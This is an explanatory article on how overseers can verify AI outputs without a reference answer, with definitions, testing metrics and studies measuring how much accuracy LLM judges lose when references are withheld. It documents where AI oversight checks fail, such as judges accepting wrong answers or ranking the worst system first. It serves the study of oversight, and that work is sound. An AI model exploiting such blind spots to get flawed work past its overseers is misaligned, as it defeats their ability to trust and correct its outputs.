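# What an overseer can verify when no reference document exists

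## What does it mean to check a claim with nothing to compare it to?

Reference-free verification means checking an AI system's output without an answer key, source text, marking scheme or worked solution to compare it to. People need it whenever they ask a model for something new, such as a proof of an open conjecture, a finding from a fresh experiment, a forecast or a multi-year plan. A checker can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, ask a second model for criticism, search the literature, check a proof with a computer program, trace a number back to the file it came from, or test whether the parts of the output are consistent with each other.

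The overseer is the person or program that must decide whether to accept an output. A reference is anything authoritative that the overseer could compare the output with. Ground truth is what is actually true, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A judge is a language model that the overseer asks whether an output is correct or acceptable. Grounding a judge means giving it the material that the output had to be consistent with, such as the article that a summary is based on. A reference-free check uses no reference for the particular output under review, although its designers may have used many references to build it.

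A reference can contain errors, though people often treat it as the ground truth. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), experts mark errors in both the machine translations and the human reference translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found from these annotations that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error. Kim and colleagues then deliberately corrupted some references, for example by replacing a lesser-known painter's name with Pablo Picasso's. The metric chrF, which counts the character sequences that two texts share, gave an unchanged translation a higher score against the corrupted reference in 98% of segments. For MetricX-24, a metric trained on human ratings, the figure was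 23%.

An invented case makes the terms concrete. A school authority asks an AI agent to try out a new tutoring method, and the agent returns a paper. In it the agent

- (a) quotes a figure from an earlier study;
- (b) reports a mean of 3.47 from 20 pupils, with one whole-number rating from 1 to 5 for each pupil;
- (c) proves a mathematical bound in an appendix;
- (d) states that it ran the analysis with five random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices;
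- (e) concludes that the method raises scores;
- (f) recommends a three-year roll-out and gives a forecast of the results.

The official who must accept or reject this paper is the overseer.

### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose the official opens the earlier study behind claim (a) and finds the same figure there. The agent has been faithful to its source, but the figure could still be false if the earlier researchers made a mistake. If the agent had noticed their mistake and silently corrected it, the claim would be true but no longer faithful to the source.

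*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The paper defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that the article does not support. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the article, and extrinsic ones add material that isn't in it. For example, one article reports Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. It doesn't mention the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one model's summary both correctly give it as 2016. The paper calls this a factual hallucination. Such cases were rare at the time, as over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the sample were wrong.

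A model may correct a false input instead of reporting it faithfully. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked models to turn small sets of facts, some deliberately altered, into sentences using only the input. One altered input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. A faithful sentence would have repeated that date, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year.

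*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies the same pair of terms to language models in general. A factuality hallucination conflicts with known facts, as when a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's text or instruction, as when a user asks for a translation into Arabic and receives an English remark about the ocean.

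Many sentences fall between the clear cases because a reader can confirm them only with some knowledge from outside the text. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines this group. A summary sentence is supported if the document logically implies it, and contradicting if the document implies that it is false. It is "Out-Dependent" if the document implies it only when combined with relevant outside knowledge. It is fabricated if the document neither implies it nor rules it out, and adding that knowledge does not establish it. In the paper's example, the document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket, and the summary says that he wins the Masters Tournament. A reader can confirm the summary only by knowing that the jacket is the winner's prize. Among 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% on average across models were Out-Dependent, and about 6% of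 GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. An overseer who asks a judge to assess faithfulness therefore has to state how much outside knowledge the judge may use.

These definitions work for summaries but not for discoveries. If the tutoring method really does raise scores and nobody knew it before, then neither the earlier literature nor common knowledge implies claim (e), so the claim is fabricated under the definition. A new result normally lacks support in existing texts, so that lack is weak evidence about whether the result is true.

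Judges also mix the two questions to some degree. Kochelka and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3 to rate faithfulness alone, from 1 to 5. Its ratings were higher than those of human annotators by 0.35 points when the input facts were true and by 0.16 points when they were counterfactual. The difference between the two cases is small, but it means a faithfulness score can slightly reflect the judge's beliefs about the world.

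### Three ways of having no reference

In the mildest case, the *withheld reference*, a reference exists but the judge does not see it. The earlier study behind claim (a) is in a library, but a judge that receives only the agent's paper cannot consult it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) describes this problem in solar cell research. A judge that reads a fluent passage reporting an efficiency of 16.5% cannot tell whether the number belongs to the paper's best cell, an untreated control or a secondary device. Fetching the missing document solves the problem.

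Sometimes no document holds the answer, but somebody could work it out. Nobody has yet checked the proof in claim (c), but a mathematician could go through it line by line, or a proof-checking program could verify it if someone first translated it into a formal language. Likewise, if the agent in claim (d) kept no log of its runs, the official could have the analysis repeated with five seeds. In these cases the overseer faces an *uncomputed answer*, and the obstacle is the work needed to get it.

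An *unknown answer* cannot yet be fetched or computed. The forecast in claim (f) covers the next three years, so the evidence that would settle it does not exist yet. Claim (e) is a borderline case. A trial with thousands of pupils would go a long way towards an answer, so one could call the answer uncomputed, but the school authority has to decide before anyone could finish such a trial. Whether an answer counts as uncomputed or unknown depends on how much time and money the overseer has.

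### Earlier forms of the problem

Software testers met this difficulty decades before language models. After a program runs on a test input, someone must decide whether the output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle is easy to write for a program that squares numbers, but may be impossible to write for a program meant to find an answer that people do not have. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her two conditions correspond closely to the unknown answer and the uncomputed answer.

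Testers responded with partial oracles, which can judge some of a program's behaviour but not all of it. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they deal with. In 317 of them, the oracle comes from a formal specification of what the program should do. In another 245, it comes from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of an angle *x* can still check that a program returns the same value for *x* and 180° − *x*, although a program that returns zero for every angle would also pass. A further 76 publications rely on faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 deal with how to cope when there is no automatic oracle and a human must check the output.

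Barr and colleagues also treat ground truth as an oracle, an imaginary one that always gives the right answer and that testers can have only in trivial cases. Measured against it, a real oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general, an oracle cannot be both. The course essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore defines an oracle more modestly, as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passes. A tester using such a tool can still pass a faulty program (a miss) or fail a correct one (a false alarm).

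In *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) predicted the quality of machine-translated sentences without using reference translations, a task that researchers had begun studying a few years earlier as confidence estimation. They computed up to 84 features for each translated sentence, including the ratio of its length to the original's and the average number of alternative translations per word in the original. They then trained a statistical model to predict human scores from those features. On a scale from 1 to 5, its predictions were off by about 1.1 points on average.

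Checking a translation without a reference is now called quality estimation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) explains that "reference-free" here means only that the system has no human translation to compare against. It still reads the sentence in the original language. Given the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" and the English "I don't speak Spanish!", it can find the errors by comparing the two. An overseer checking a new research finding often has neither a model answer nor a source to compare it with.

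### Measuring a check when the answers are known

An experimenter must know which outputs are wrong to report what share of them a check lets through, even when the check itself uses no reference. For example, WMT (2026) made reference translations an optional input for the systems in its evaluation contest and added a task in which a system must judge whether a translation is free of errors. The organisers score the systems' answers against human ratings.

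The natural experiment is therefore to take questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge, which puts it in exactly the same position as when the reference is withheld. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judge with the same prompt in two conditions that differed only in whether the judge saw the material that the output had to respect ("informed") or not ("blind"). In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an answer. The judge found no fault with this careful reply in three blind runs. It flagged the reply when it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot. Judges generally lose accuracy when experimenters withhold the reference in this way.

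Experimenters can imitate an uncomputed answer by doing the laborious work once and hiding the result, so their findings cover only questions that someone had the resources to answer. They cannot directly imitate an unknown answer. They can wait for events to settle a forecast, or extrapolate from questions with known answers. But solved questions may be easier than unsolved ones, and the judge may have seen their solutions in its training data. If it has, the experiment will overstate how well the judge would do on a new problem.

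A made-up experiment can illustrate the usual measures. A check examines 200 outputs, 100 wrong and 100 correct. It passes 30 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the check passes, here 30 out of 100. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it fails, here 10 out of 100. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a check that fails everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Some researchers combine the two into *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong outputs caught (here 70%) and the share of correct outputs passed (90%). The check's balanced accuracy is therefore 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

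The overseer cannot tell from these rates alone what share of the accepted outputs are wrong, because that also depends on what share of the incoming outputs are wrong. In the example, the check accepts 120 outputs, and 30 of them, or one in four, are wrong. If nine out of ten incoming outputs were wrong, as could easily happen with attempts at a hard open problem, the same check would accept 27 wrong outputs for every 9 correct ones, so three quarters of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

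*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of verdicts after removing the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the example, the check agrees with the truth on 160 of 200 outputs, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Chance would give 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The correction for chance matters most when a batch is mostly correct or mostly incorrect. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Researchers often use a weighted kappa for ratings on a scale, as Kochelka and colleagues did. It counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 4 and 5.

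Some checks return a suspicion score instead of a verdict. The usual measure of such a check is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The overseer must still choose the score above which to reject an answer. In this example, a cut-off of 0.45 lets one wrong answer through and rejects one correct answer, while a cut-off of 0.3 rejects both wrong answers and the same correct one.

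## How much accuracy does a judge lose when the reference is withheld?

How much accuracy judges lose depends mostly on the task. They lose the most on questions with one correct answer that takes a lot of work to find. They lose less on open-ended work such as research reports, partly because they judge it poorly even with a reference.

### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

The most detailed measurement comes from *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* by Han, Zhou and Yuan, which uses 755 questions about perovskites, a family of crystalline materials used in solar cells. A query to a database of 45,441 experimental devices can answer each question exactly. Some questions ask for a value from a single paper, while others ask for a count, median or trend that can depend on hundreds of papers.

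Six systems, all using the same small model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question, giving 4,530 answers. One answered from memory alone, four searched the literature first in different ways, and the sixth could also query the database in SQL. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct under fixed rules, which allowed, for example, a 5% error for a median.

Three judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect in three conditions, without being told which system had written it. In the first, the judge received the computed answer and the rule for how close to it an answer had to be. In the second, it received up to eight passages that the system had retrieved and, for the SQL system, the queries and their results. In the third, it received only the question and the answer. The strongest judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The other two, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, are open models small enough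 to run on one consumer graphics card.

| Judge | Extra material | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share judged correct (true share 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | None | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
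| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | None | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | None | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes when it had the computed answer, with a kappa of 0.982. Without the answer, its kappa fell to 0.557. The retrieved passages raised it only to 0.576, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. Eight passages contain too little information to check a median over hundreds of papers. The small models' kappa fell to about 0.1 without the answer, close to chance. The retrieved passages more than doubled it, but only to about 0.25.

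Opus 5.5 still judged 84.9% of the answers correctly when it saw nothing extra, but rejecting every answer would have been correct for 79.6%. Qwen3-14B judged only 55.2% correctly.

The loss was greatest for questions that compare two materials or ask about a trend over several years. Opus 5.5's kappa was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends when it had the computed answer, but at most 0.09 for either when it didn't. It also accepted 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a value in a single paper when it had no extra material, and 30% when it had the passages, although such questions seem much easier to check.

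Asking the judge again would not have helped much. When Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded a second time without any extra material, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same. They also found that some database records behind their answer key probably described cells under indoor light, which can make the efficiency look higher than it would under standard sunlight. Six of the 755 computed answers depended on suspicious records, but removing those questions changed kappa by at most 0.005.

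### Accurate averages from inaccurate verdicts

With the retrieved material, Opus 5.5 judged 20.8% of the answers correct, and 20.4% actually were. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the judge worked well.

Out of every 1,000 answers, 204 were correct and 796 were wrong. Opus 5.5 rejected about 68 of the correct answers and accepted about 71 of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted about 207 answers in total, close to the 204 that were correct, even though about 139 of its verdicts were wrong. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can use them to correct a distorted average, but not to identify which verdicts were wrong.

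Opus 5.5's errors also nearly cancelled for the SQL system alone. Given the system's queries and their results, Opus 5.5 judged 52.2% of the answers correct, close to the true figure of 52.6%, although it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones. When it saw only the question and answer, the errors no longer cancelled, and it judged 66.4% of the answers correct.

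Many people use judges to choose between systems, so Han and colleagues also compared the judges' rankings of six systems with the true ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Opus 5.5 ordered all 15 pairs correctly when given the computed answers (tau 1.00), 14 when given the retrieved material (0.87) and 13 when given neither (0.73). The large gap between the best system, at 52.6%, and the worst, at 4.2%, made the ranking somewhat easier.

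That gap did not help the small models. With no extra material, Qwen3-14B ordered 8 of the 15 pairs correctly (tau 0.07) and Qwen3-8B ordered 9 (0.20), while random guessing would average 7.5. Both ranked the worst system, which answered from memory, first. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. A developer who relied on either judge would have dropped the literature search and the database.

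### How far an overseer can trust an acceptance

An overseer usually wants to know how likely an answer is to be correct once the judge has accepted it. Let *p* be the share of all answers that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. Then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

For Opus 5.5 without extra material, *p* is 0.204, *a* is 0.111 and *r* is 0.307. Correct answers it accepts make up 0.204 × 0.693 = 0.141 of all answers, and wrong answers it accepts make up 0.796 × 0.111 = 0.088. An accepted answer is therefore correct about 62% of the time (0.141 / 0.229). With the computed answer, the same calculation gives 99.6%.

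When Qwen3-14B judges without extra material, 25% of the answers it accepts are correct. An answer picked at random is correct 20.4% of the time, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the judge's acceptance. Even with the computed answer, only 67% of the answers Qwen3-14B accepts are correct, and only 58% of those Qwen3-8B accepts. On this measure, a weak judge with the reference does about as well as a strong judge without it.

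Rejections by Opus 5.5 are more trustworthy. About 92% of the answers it rejected without extra material were wrong. An overseer with plenty of candidate answers could use it to discard the bad ones, but would also lose 31% of the good ones.

An overseer who measures a judge's error rates on one system's answers can't assume that they hold for another system. If the error rates of Opus 5.5 stayed the same, its acceptances would become more reliable as the answering systems improved, and would be right 86% of the time if half of the answers were correct. The SQL system provides a rough test, as 52.6% of its answers were correct. But this better system's wrong answers were harder to spot. Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of them, compared with only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from the systems that searched text. Of every 1,000 answers from the SQL system, Opus 5.5 accepted about 443 correct ones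 and 221 wrong ones, so an acceptance was right only two thirds of the time.

### Olympiad proofs

A mathematical proof contains its whole argument, so a judge should in principle be able to check it without looking anything up. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* with 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and inserted errors into most of them, such as logical gaps or theorems that do not apply. They meant each error to lose a certain number of points under the official-style marking scheme, which gives grades from 0 to 7.

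Two experts graded the solutions independently. Their agreement was 0.76 on a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and 85% of their grades were within one point of each other. The models graded the same solutions with both a reference solution and the marking scheme, and again with neither. The table gives results for the average of 16 grades per solution from each model, rounded to a whole grade.

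| Grader | Weighted kappa with reference and scheme | Weighted kappa without | Average error in points with | Average error in points without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
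| GPT-5-Mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |

*A positive error means that the model gave higher grades than the experts. The two DeepSeek models reasoned before grading.*

With these ordinary ways of grading, no model reached 0.70, a level some educational testing specialists consider acceptable for automated scoring. The best result was 0.69 with the reference and scheme, and 0.53 without them.

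The five models that graded best with the reference all did worse without it, losing between 0.10 and 0.27. The other four in the table improved, and GPT-5-Mini had the best result of any model without a reference. Ospanov and colleagues looked at some of the small models' gradings and found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented things instead. Because some models gained and others lost, the average benefit of the reference and scheme was only 0.06 when each model's most frequent grade was the one counted.

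The experiment removed the reference solution and the marking scheme together, so it can't separate their effects. The marking scheme sets how many points to deduct for a gap in a proof, so a model without it can find the gap and still give the wrong score. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from the missing scoring rules rather than from failing to find errors. The experiment also used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

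### Are judges too generous without a reference?

The small models in the solar-cell experiment accepted far too many answers. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the prompt. Without the reference answer, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings.

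A judge might reverse a verdict simply by copying what the reference suggests, so Chalamalasetti and Vajjala compared some of the changed verdicts with human annotations. The changes generally agreed with the annotations. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. The 85% figure is the highest they found, so it shouldn't be read as typical.

Other judges become stricter when they lose the reference. In the Olympiad experiment, eight of the nine models in the table gave lower grades without the reference and scheme, and seven of them graded below the experts on average. On the solar-cell questions, Opus 5.5 accepted some wrong answers but also rejected almost a third of the correct ones, so its overall average was only slightly too high. An overseer who lowers every score to compensate for generosity would make a strict judge's scores less accurate.

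### Tool calls and references that are too narrow

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect when judges evaluated voice assistants that answer customers and can call tools, such as a hotel search. The researchers turned 313 requests from the Confetti benchmark into speech with six synthetic voices. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged three assistants' responses, with and without seeing the tool call that the benchmark lists as correct.

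All three assistants scored higher without the reference. Averaged over both judges, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live rose from 80.4% to 85.1%, Qwen3-Omni from 77.4% to 83.6%, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 from 69.6% to 76.6%, so the ranking stayed the same. With GPT-5 as the only judge, however, the top two assistants swapped places. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live led Qwen3-Omni by 78.8% to 77.1% with the reference but trailed it by 81.1% to 83.4% without it.

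Some of the extra acceptances were reasonable. When a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, an assistant correctly named Kingston and described the city. The benchmark required it to call a search tool first, so both judges rejected the response when they saw the reference, but they accepted it when they didn't. In another case, a user asked for a hotel in Portland and the assistant asked for the dates of the stay. The benchmark required an immediate search. Without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the assistant's response and GPT-5 rejected it. The human annotators agreed with Gemini.

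It is unclear how many of the other extra acceptances were correct. The published prompt for judging without the reference covered only whether the assistant had chosen the right tool, or had rightly chosen none, so a call to the right tool with a misheard date could pass. Such wrong values were the most common new error when Laskar and colleagues gave the assistants speech instead of text. The stable ranking is weak evidence that the verdicts were accurate, because it covers only three assistants. The researchers consider judging without references useful when no labels exist, but advise using several judges.

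Other experiments confirm that a reference can mislead a judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges that see only reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from a correct reference summary; the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with it and 0.565 without it. Seeing the original article raised the judge's precision (the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

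### Which tasks have steep drops?

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on several kinds of long text. In one task, the judges decided whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer. Withholding the reference reduced accuracy from 82% to 71% for GPT-5.2, from 82% to 62% for GLM-5.1, and from 89% to 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

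The results were mixed when the judges had to pick which of several texts experts would prefer. On a set of 200 Chinese research reports, all three judges lost between 8 and 9 percentage points without a reference. On a newer set of 640 reports, GPT-5.2 lost 15 points, GLM-5.1 hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 4. When judging the content of scientific surveys, all three agreed with the experts more often without a reference. Despite these smaller losses, the judges were sometimes unreliable. When judging the insight of medical reviews, for example, none of the three agreed with the experts more than 51% of the time, with or without a reference.

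A judge trained for grading may also lose less accuracy. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes judges fine-tuned to work in six languages. The best one had a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

Judges therefore lose the most accuracy when the withheld reference contains a definite answer they can't easily work out, such as a statistic from hundreds of papers or the result of a long calculation. The next largest drops are in proof grading, for models that can make good use of a reference. Drops are smaller for tool calls, where the judge can see the conversation and the available tools, and for reports and summaries, where the reference is only one of many good texts. In the invented tutoring paper, an official would have more reason to distrust an unaided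 judge on a computed result than to expect a model report to help it judge the roll-out plan.

Most of the named judges in these experiments are no longer current. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen3 models are all at least a year old, and newer models may do better on the same tasks. Results from the most recent judge, Claude Opus 5.5, show that a large loss of accuracy was still possible in late 2026, but they cover only one scientific field.

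## Why does the loss occur, and can a stronger judge make it up?

A judge may do badly without a reference because it lacks information or ability. It lacks information if the verdict depends on something that neither the output nor the judge's own knowledge contains. It lacks ability if it can't work out the answer even though the question contains everything needed to do so. A stronger judge can make up for a lack of ability, but missing information usually has to come from outside.

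### Missing information

In information theory, the data-processing inequality states that processing a text cannot add information about anything outside it. Let *W* be the material that an output had to respect, *Y* the output, and *V* a verdict that the judge computes from *Y* alone. Then

I(*W*; *V*) ≤ I(*W*; *Y*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

In the house example from Kumar and colleagues, the assistant replied that its passages did not allow an answer. This was wrong because one passage gave a price range. The same reply would have been right if the passages had not mentioned cost, so a judge given only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart.

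The inequality in this form assumes that the judge has no other source, but a language model also has knowledge from its training. A judge that knows the capital of Saudi Arabia can reject "Jeddah" without a source. Knowing typical building costs is less useful in the house example, because it doesn't reveal what the passages said. The inequality also ignores the effort needed to work out an answer. A long multiplication fully determines its answer, so a judge that gets it wrong has enough information but lacks the ability to use it.

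Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested whether a better judge could compensate for a missing source. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Although Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst score with the document was far better than the best score without it. The researchers acknowledge that three judges are too few to establish a ceiling for all judges.

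Whether a source helped depended on where the evidence for an error was. Before scoring, the researchers sorted 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence was outside the output. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence was outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when all of it was inside.

The judge also needed the right source. It made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right one and 20.9 with an unrelated one of similar length. When given only the three sentences of the right source closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source.

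The judge did worse with a reference summary added to the original article because it wrongly flagged more correct sentences, 70% compared with 31% with the article alone. It may have treated accurate sentences as unsupported because the summary, which leaves out most of the article, didn't cover them. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference answer, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference answer.

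Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on W. Ross Ashby's theory of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They wrote down 83 testable clauses before running the experiments, but only in a private repository. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions failed, so the study is much stronger evidence for the measured differences between judges with and without a source than for the theory. In some comparisons, a language model decided whether a complaint matched a known error, and no person checked its decisions. The results for the 1,100 claims don't depend on that step.

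### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

In the same study, models revised their own outputs after receiving a judge's feedback. The main test used instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords. The "blind" judge saw the response but not the instruction. In the second test, it saw a question and answer without the source, and in the third, an arithmetic solution without the problem.

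| Feedback | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from an automatic checker with the right answers | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge's feedback led the models to repair 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, the models repaired 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of the judge's feedback and revision lowered the share of constraints met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

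Real judges usually see the user's request, so hiding the whole instruction is a severe test. In a follow-up, the judge saw the request with only the constraints removed, and compliance still fell by 8 percentage points. Blind feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 also lowered results in all three tests, though the loss in arithmetic was within statistical noise for both judges. When Haiku was given the missing material, its feedback improved results in all three.

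### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of the judge's ability. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, and the researchers added 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning. Human experts marked 1,200 responses from six language models. Five of the models then marked the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table shows three of these judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

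| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human-written answer, judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. The small Qwen model with a human-written answer did better than GPT-4o with its own answer, especially on questions that the judge couldn't answer.

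Judges' tendency to accept answers can explain part of such a gap. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that 11 judges marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than were correct. When a judge can solve a question, other models often can too, so a lenient judge looks accurate on it. After allowing for this, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving questions and judging answers. However, leniency can't explain all of Krumdick and colleagues' results. In another of their tests, each judge had to choose between one correct and one wrong response, and GPT-4o's kappa without a reference still fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on the others.

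Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability *c*. It then accepts a correct answer with probability *c*. To accept a wrong answer, it must make a mistake and land on the same wrong answer, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. Its AUROC is therefore

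½ + (*ck* − 1) / [2(*k* − 1)].

With four options and a judge that solves 60% of the questions, the formula gives 0.73. If the judge solves only 25%, the rate for random guessing, its verdicts are no better than chance. The formula gives an upper limit, because a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the answering model will accept more wrong answers.

The evidence mostly fits the predicted limit. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of research mathematics questions with five options, and its AUROC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions it solved 57% and had an AUROC of 0.74, below the predicted limit of 0.78. Claude Haiku exceeded its limit on graduate science questions, where its AUROC was 0.79 and the limit was 0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading a proposed answer may have helped Haiku find the solution, or that differences in difficulty between questions inflated its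 AUROC. They also warn against using published benchmark scores for *c*. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84% when they counted only the questions it finished, but 63% when they counted unfinished ones as failures.

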